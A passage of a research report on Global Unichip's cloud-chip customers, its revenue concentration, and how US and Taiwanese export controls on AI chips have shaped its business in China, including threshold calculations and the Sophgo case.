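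It is also unclear which Axion the newspaper meant. Google's cloud customers were already using one version. Arm, which licenses the processor cores in that chip, says Spotify saw roughly 250% better performance with it. Either Google planned to order many more of that chip in 2026, or the report was about a newer version.

GUC's later results are reasonably consistent with this account. According to 三立新聞網's *ASIC大廠前8月合併營收飆逾百億 目標價調升！最大股東是台積電* (2026), the Taiwanese investment adviser 統一投顧 attributed GUC's growing chip sales to strong orders from a cloud company's CPU project. In October, 三立新聞網's *台積電親兒子EPS上看214 法人喊下一檔萬金股* (2026) put GUC's third-quarter revenue far above the company's guidance and cited additional CPU orders as one reason.

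Google is the best guess for the unnamed customer, because Commercial Times linked GUC to Google's Axion. Microsoft and Amazon are also possible, since TSMC makes Microsoft's Arm-based Cobalt 200 CPU and Amazon's Graviton5 on 3-nanometre processes.

### Meta and the rest

Reports say Broadcom helps Meta develop its MTIA family of AI chips. TrendForce named Broadcom as co-developer of MTIA v2 in May 2025, and a month later Commercial Times reported that it had a supporting role in MTIA T1, a 3-nanometre training chip. Broadcom has confirmed that Meta is a customer. Meta plans a new MTIA chip roughly every six months, so it could well use more than one design firm, but that is no reason to assume GUC is one of them.

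Most other large American projects also have reported partners. Google has Broadcom and MediaTek for its AI chips, Amazon has used Marvell for Trainium2 and Alchip for Trainium3, and OpenAI has signed with Broadcom. Maia is the only American AI chip for which TrendForce's May 2025 survey lists GUC.

Coverage from 2026 is more general. Chen and Chen's *Alchip, GUC, and Faraday eye 2026 growth on US CSP chip orders* says the three Taiwanese firms are benefiting from American cloud companies' push to develop their own chips.

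### How much depends on a few customers

GUC's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about NT$22.4 billion higher than in the same period of 2025. Its 3-nanometre products accounted for NT$19.3 billion, or 86%, of the increase and now bring in about half of all revenue.

Few companies can afford to develop a 3-nanometre chip and order it in large numbers, so that half probably comes from a handful of customers. The unnamed cloud CPU may be the largest part. Maia 200 could also contribute, since it uses a 3-nanometre process and GUC's revenue jumped in the quarter before Microsoft deployed it. Cryptocurrency-mining chips could be another part.

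Monthly sales also suggest a few very large orders. They rose about 70% in four months, from NT$4.9 billion in June (TechNews, *年增 103.72%！創意 6 月營收 49.29 億元，看好 ASIC 後市*, 2026) to NT$7.1 billion in September and NT$8.4 billion in October. It is unlikely that many small customers all happened to order more at once.

Losing its largest customer would hurt GUC's profit less than its revenue. Assuming a 15% gross margin, the NT$22.6 billion that GUC's 3-nanometre chips brought in over nine months would have produced about NT$3.4 billion of gross profit, roughly a third of its total gross profit.

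Demand for CPUs looks strong for now. In April 2026, DIGITIMES reported that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with ordinary software, had caused a rush for them. But in March, Arm had announced its own data-centre CPU, and DIGITIMES named GUC among the companies that would be affected. A cloud company that buys a finished processor from Arm doesn't need a design firm to help it make one.

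## Which Chinese AI-chip firms did GUC serve, and what did export controls change?

Neither GUC's accounts nor the most detailed press report on its business in China names its Chinese clients, so it is unknown which Chinese AI-chip firms it served, if any. GUC sold more to China in 2024 than it had before the first broad US controls on AI chips in October 2022, but by late 2024 it said it had no Chinese customers for chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The controls seem to have limited the kinds of chips GUC could sell in China more than its total sales there.

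### Traces of Chinese AI work

GUC's audited accounts for 2021, republished on the site FinancialReports, break down sales by region and by type of chip, but don't show chip types within each region. Sales of chips for AI and machine learning rose from NT$1.48 billion in 2020 to NT$2.62 billion in 2021, while sales to China rose from NT$3.05 billion to NT$5.55 billion. Even if all the AI chips had gone to China, they would have made up only 47% of sales there in 2021.

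A Chinese AI chip may have gone into production in 2021. GUC sold no finished 7-nanometre chips in 2020 and NT$1.4 billion of them in 2021. AI revenue rose by NT$1.1 billion, and revenue from China grew more than revenue from any other region. An unnamed "Customer A" passed 10% of GUC's revenue, with purchases of NT$1.6 billion. One Chinese AI chip could explain all of this, but so could several unrelated projects.

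Phytium, a Chinese processor company, was a client of Alchip. In April 2021 the US put Phytium on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Alchip stopped shipments to Phytium. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Phytium had supplied about 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020. GUC depended less on any single client. Its largest customer that year, which was unnamed, accounted for 11% of revenue.

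### China's share of sales

| Period | Sales to China, NT$ billion | Share of GUC's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 3.0 | 22% |
| 2021 | 5.6 | 37% |
| January to September 2024 | About 6.3 | 33% |
| All of 2024 | 6.3 to 8.3 | 25% to 33% |

The 33% comes from TrendForce's *Trump’s Tariff Storm Spurs Taiwan’s ASIC Firms to Seek Refuge* (2024), which cites GUC's website. The full-year range is calculated from Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q4 2024 earnings summary*, which reports that the US made up 41% of sales in the last quarter, and that Taiwan, China and the US together made up 75%. That leaves at most 34% for China. The missing years make it impossible to say when China's share peaked.

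Still, GUC sold more to China in nine months of 2024 than in all of 2021, after two rounds of US export controls. The controls had little effect on total sales to China because GUC's main Chinese clients bought consumer chips made on older processes, which the rules don't target, according to a Commercial Times report cited by TrendForce.

China's share of GUC's revenue can also fall without GUC losing any Chinese orders. Late in 2024, North American cryptocurrency customers were buying heavily, and the category made up mainly of mining chips reached 26% of quarterly sales. Cloud chips then grew much faster. If GUC had sold China the same NT$6.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 as in the first nine months of 2024, China's share would have dropped from 33% to 14% because revenue had more than doubled.

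Quartr's digest for those nine months of 2026 doesn't split revenue by region, but it puts revenue outside the cloud category at NT$7.7 billion, or about 17% of the total. That is a rough ceiling on the Chinese clients' share if they still buy mostly consumer, car and industrial chips. Their share could be higher if some of the mining or data-centre chips go to China.

Management has said little about the change. In its 2025 business report, GUC calls export controls "rapidly changing" and promises a prudent approach with "rigorous review procedures", but it doesn't attribute any lost revenue to them. In the same report, GUC attributes a 12% fall in consumer-chip revenue to uncertainty over tariffs.

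Export controls may have slowed GUC's growth, since Chinese companies wanted AI chips and GUC had the skills to help design them. Its accounts would not show any such loss, and nobody outside the company knows how many projects it turned down.

### Why American rules bind a Taiwanese company

The US claims authority over some foreign-made products through its foreign direct product rule. It can require a licence for a chip made with certain American software or equipment, even if the chip never passes through the US. Chip designers rely on American design software, and TSMC relies on American manufacturing equipment, so the rule can apply to practically any advanced chip that GUC handles. *AI 管制前沿* (段, 蒋 and colleagues, 2025) describes how Washington has combined this rule with technical thresholds and the Entity List into a broad system of controls.

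The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that both American and Chinese policymakers see semiconductors and AI as critical to future competitiveness. The rules affect GUC mainly by determining whether TSMC, its only foundry, may make a particular chip for a particular customer.

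### October 2022 and October 2023

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed an export licence for China if it reached 4,800 on a measure of computing speed and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. A design firm could therefore avoid the licence requirement for a powerful chip by slowing its links to other chips. Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of its A100 processor for China.

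In October 2023, BIS dropped the test of link speed and used two measures:

- Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × the peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second × the length in bits of the numbers involved. The factor of 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. TPP is therefore the usual advertised speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) times the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.
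- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic chips in square millimetres. Only chips with non-planar transistors count towards the area, which in practice means processes of about 16 nanometres and below.

A data-centre chip falls into the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters need a licence to send chips in either tier to China, though some lower-tier chips can qualify for an exception if the exporter notifies BIS first.

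Suppose a Chinese company asks GUC for an inference chip that performs 400 TOPS with 8-bit numbers on 400 square millimetres of silicon. Its TPP is 400 × 8 = 3,200, and its performance density is 3,200 ÷ 400 = 8. The table compares this chip with two redesigns, assuming 100 million transistors per square millimetre.

| Design | TPP | Density | October 2022 | October 2023 | Transistors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
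| 400 TOPS, 400 mm² | 3,200 | 8.0 | Below threshold | Upper tier | 40 billion |
| 400 TOPS, 640 mm² | 3,200 | 5.0 | Below threshold | Lower tier | 64 billion |
| 190 TOPS, 250 mm² | 1,520 | 6.1 | Below threshold | Below thresholds | 25 billion |

Spreading the same performance over more silicon moves the chip to the lower tier of export controls but doesn't exempt it. Avoiding the controls without reducing performance would take more than 2,000 square millimetres of silicon, which would be very expensive. The practical choice is to make the chip less than half as fast, though the customer may then no longer want it.

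The 2023 rule also covered companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery, so a Chinese client couldn't avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

### The Sophgo case

These thresholds work only if the companies in the supply chain know who a chip is for. In October 2024 the teardown firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die, the silicon inside a chip package, in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC wasn't allowed to make such chips for it. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip company with ties to the mining-equipment maker Bitmain, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The US added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

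A foundry receives a chip's layout but no proof of where the finished chips will go. RCR Wireless' *AI Infra Insights* reports that TSMC later acknowledged it can't guarantee that its chips stay away from restricted parties, since it can't easily track them after selling to an intermediary. A turnkey design firm is one such intermediary, so it has to vet its customers for the foundry as well as for itself.

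There is no public evidence that GUC had any part in the Sophgo order. The case is relevant to GUC's business because GUC is a turnkey supplier, but that role is no reason to suspect the company.

Other Chinese customers felt the consequences within weeks. In November 2024 the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 relayed reports that the US had ordered TSMC to stop supplying chips for AI servers to China. A broker expected TSMC to look especially closely at large designs that use CoWoS, and estimated that Chinese AI server chips made up about 1% of TSMC's revenue. The broker listed Sophgo, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the start-up MetaX as TSMC customers, which doesn't show that GUC worked for any of them.

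TrendForce's *US Is Reportedly Tightening Standards* (2024) gives a much larger figure, 5–10% of revenue, but that covers all Chinese customers. Its worst case is the loss of all that revenue. GUC said the same month that it had no HBM-related customers in China, so closer checks on the largest AI chips probably threatened little of its remaining revenue.

### December 2024: the memory itself

BIS next restricted HBM as a separate product. The rule covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so its density is around 10. Every type of HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit.

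A Chinese company could then no longer freely buy HBM stacks and have them assembled in China. BIS still judged processors that already contained HBM by the processor thresholds, so in principle GUC could deliver a chip with HBM if it was slow enough. There is probably little demand for such a chip, because customers pay for HBM to supply fast processors with data.

### January 2025: guilty until shown otherwise

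The foundry due diligence rule, which took effect in January 2025, changed who has to prove what. BIS now presumes that any logic chip on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is an upper-tier data-centre chip. Unless somebody overcomes that presumption, the foundry needs a licence to supply it to a Chinese company. There are several ways to overcome it:

- The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers or counts as an authorised one.
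- The foundry packages the chip outside China and attests that the whole package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and confirms the transistor count.

The estimated transistor count is the area of each die multiplied by the typical transistor density of its process. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Of the three designs in the table, only the slow one passes. The 640-square-millimetre version does worst because the extra silicon that lowers its performance density also raises its transistor count.

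The original list of 33 approved designers included Microsoft, Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, but not GUC. GUC could still count as an authorised designer until 13 April 2026. The rule gave that status to firms headquartered in Taiwan and many US-allied countries, provided they had no Chinese parent and gave the foundry information about their customers. After that date, a firm had to apply for approval, and its application kept it authorised for 180 days. GUC's business report doesn't mention whether it applied.

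Either status would give GUC only limited help with Chinese clients. It removes a presumption about the chip, but a chip that does exceed the thresholds still needs a licence if the customer is Chinese. After the Sophgo case, GUC would also take a large risk by vouching for a design whose logic it hadn't written and whose final user it couldn't identify.

A Chinese firm with an ordinary 12-nanometre chip for cameras or cars needs an approved packager to show that the chip is harmless. GUC can provide one as part of a turnkey job. TSMC and ASE, Taiwan's largest packaging company, are both on the approved list.

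### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan requires licences to export "strategic high-tech commodities" and keeps its own list of restricted organisations. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to that list, so a Taiwanese company needs its own government's permission to supply them, even if the US allows the sale. Taiwan also classifies manufacturing technology at 14 nanometres and below as a national core technology, and stealing it for a foreign power is a serious crime.

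Taiwan must also approve GUC's investments in China. By the end of 2021, GUC had invested US$5 million of an authorised US$7 million in subsidiaries in Nanjing and Shanghai. The Nanjing office charged GUC about NT$637 million that year, mostly as manufacturing overhead, which suggests that its engineers did a good deal of project work. Under the US rules, sending design data for a controlled chip to China can itself require a licence, so GUC would probably have to keep work on such chips away from Nanjing.

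Taiwan has also pursued suspected smugglers of finished hardware. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reports that prosecutors suspect three people of smuggling Nvidia AI chips to China through Japan. The authorities detained them and seized about 50 servers, but at least one shipment had already cleared customs.

### The 2026 opening, and why it doesn't help GUC

*BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2026) describes a rule dated 13 January 2026 in which BIS agreed to consider exports of some upper-tier chips to China case by case. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip from GUC's hypothetical client, with a TPP of 3,200, would easily qualify.

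A chip that a Chinese company designs for itself would fail the other conditions. According to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*, exporters must certify that US supply is sufficient and that the order won't take foundry capacity from more advanced chips for American customers. China and Macau together may receive no more than half of the total for any model, and a Chinese company's own chip can't meet that condition because it goes almost entirely to China. The licensing rule suits Nvidia, which sells the same products around the world.

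The older thresholds stayed in place for everything else. BIS rescinded another January 2025 rule, separate from the foundry due diligence rule, that would have limited AI-chip exports to most of the world. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms, then suspended the extension for a year from 10 November. Unless BIS renewed the suspension, GUC now has to check its customers' owners against the list as well as the customers themselves.

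### Did the work stop, or move?

GUC can still serve Chinese companies that want chips on 28-nanometre and older processes, as long as neither the US nor Taiwan has blacklisted them. Those processes brought in more than half of GUC's revenue in 2021. GUC can also take on smaller advanced chips with the right packaging and paperwork. Alchip has made a similar choice. It expected only about 10% of its 2024 revenue to come from China and was turning to Chinese electric-car makers, which it saw as politically safer.

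GUC has very probably lost the chance to take a competitive Chinese data-centre chip from netlist to TSMC silicon. People disagree about whether China has lost much as a result. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China* argues that the restrictions encourage Chinese firms to develop their own technology. TrendForce's *NVIDIA and AMD Will Face Challenges in China’s AI Server Market* (2025) likewise forecast that Chinese cloud companies would rely more on domestic and in-house chips after the US tightened licensing for Nvidia and AMD in April 2025.

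By contrast, McGuire (2025) told a US congressional committee that chipmaking equipment is America's most decisive point of leverage. Nobody can make advanced chips without equipment from the US and its allies, and McGuire considers it uniquely hard for China to replace. On this view, Chinese firms will struggle to manufacture enough good chips, however many they design.

The two views are more compatible than they seem. Design work can move to China fairly quickly because it depends mainly on engineers and software, but manufacturing is much harder to move. The controls may well create more work for Chinese design firms and still leave China short of advanced chips. Because GUC is tied to TSMC, it can't take on that work when the chips are made at a Chinese foundry.
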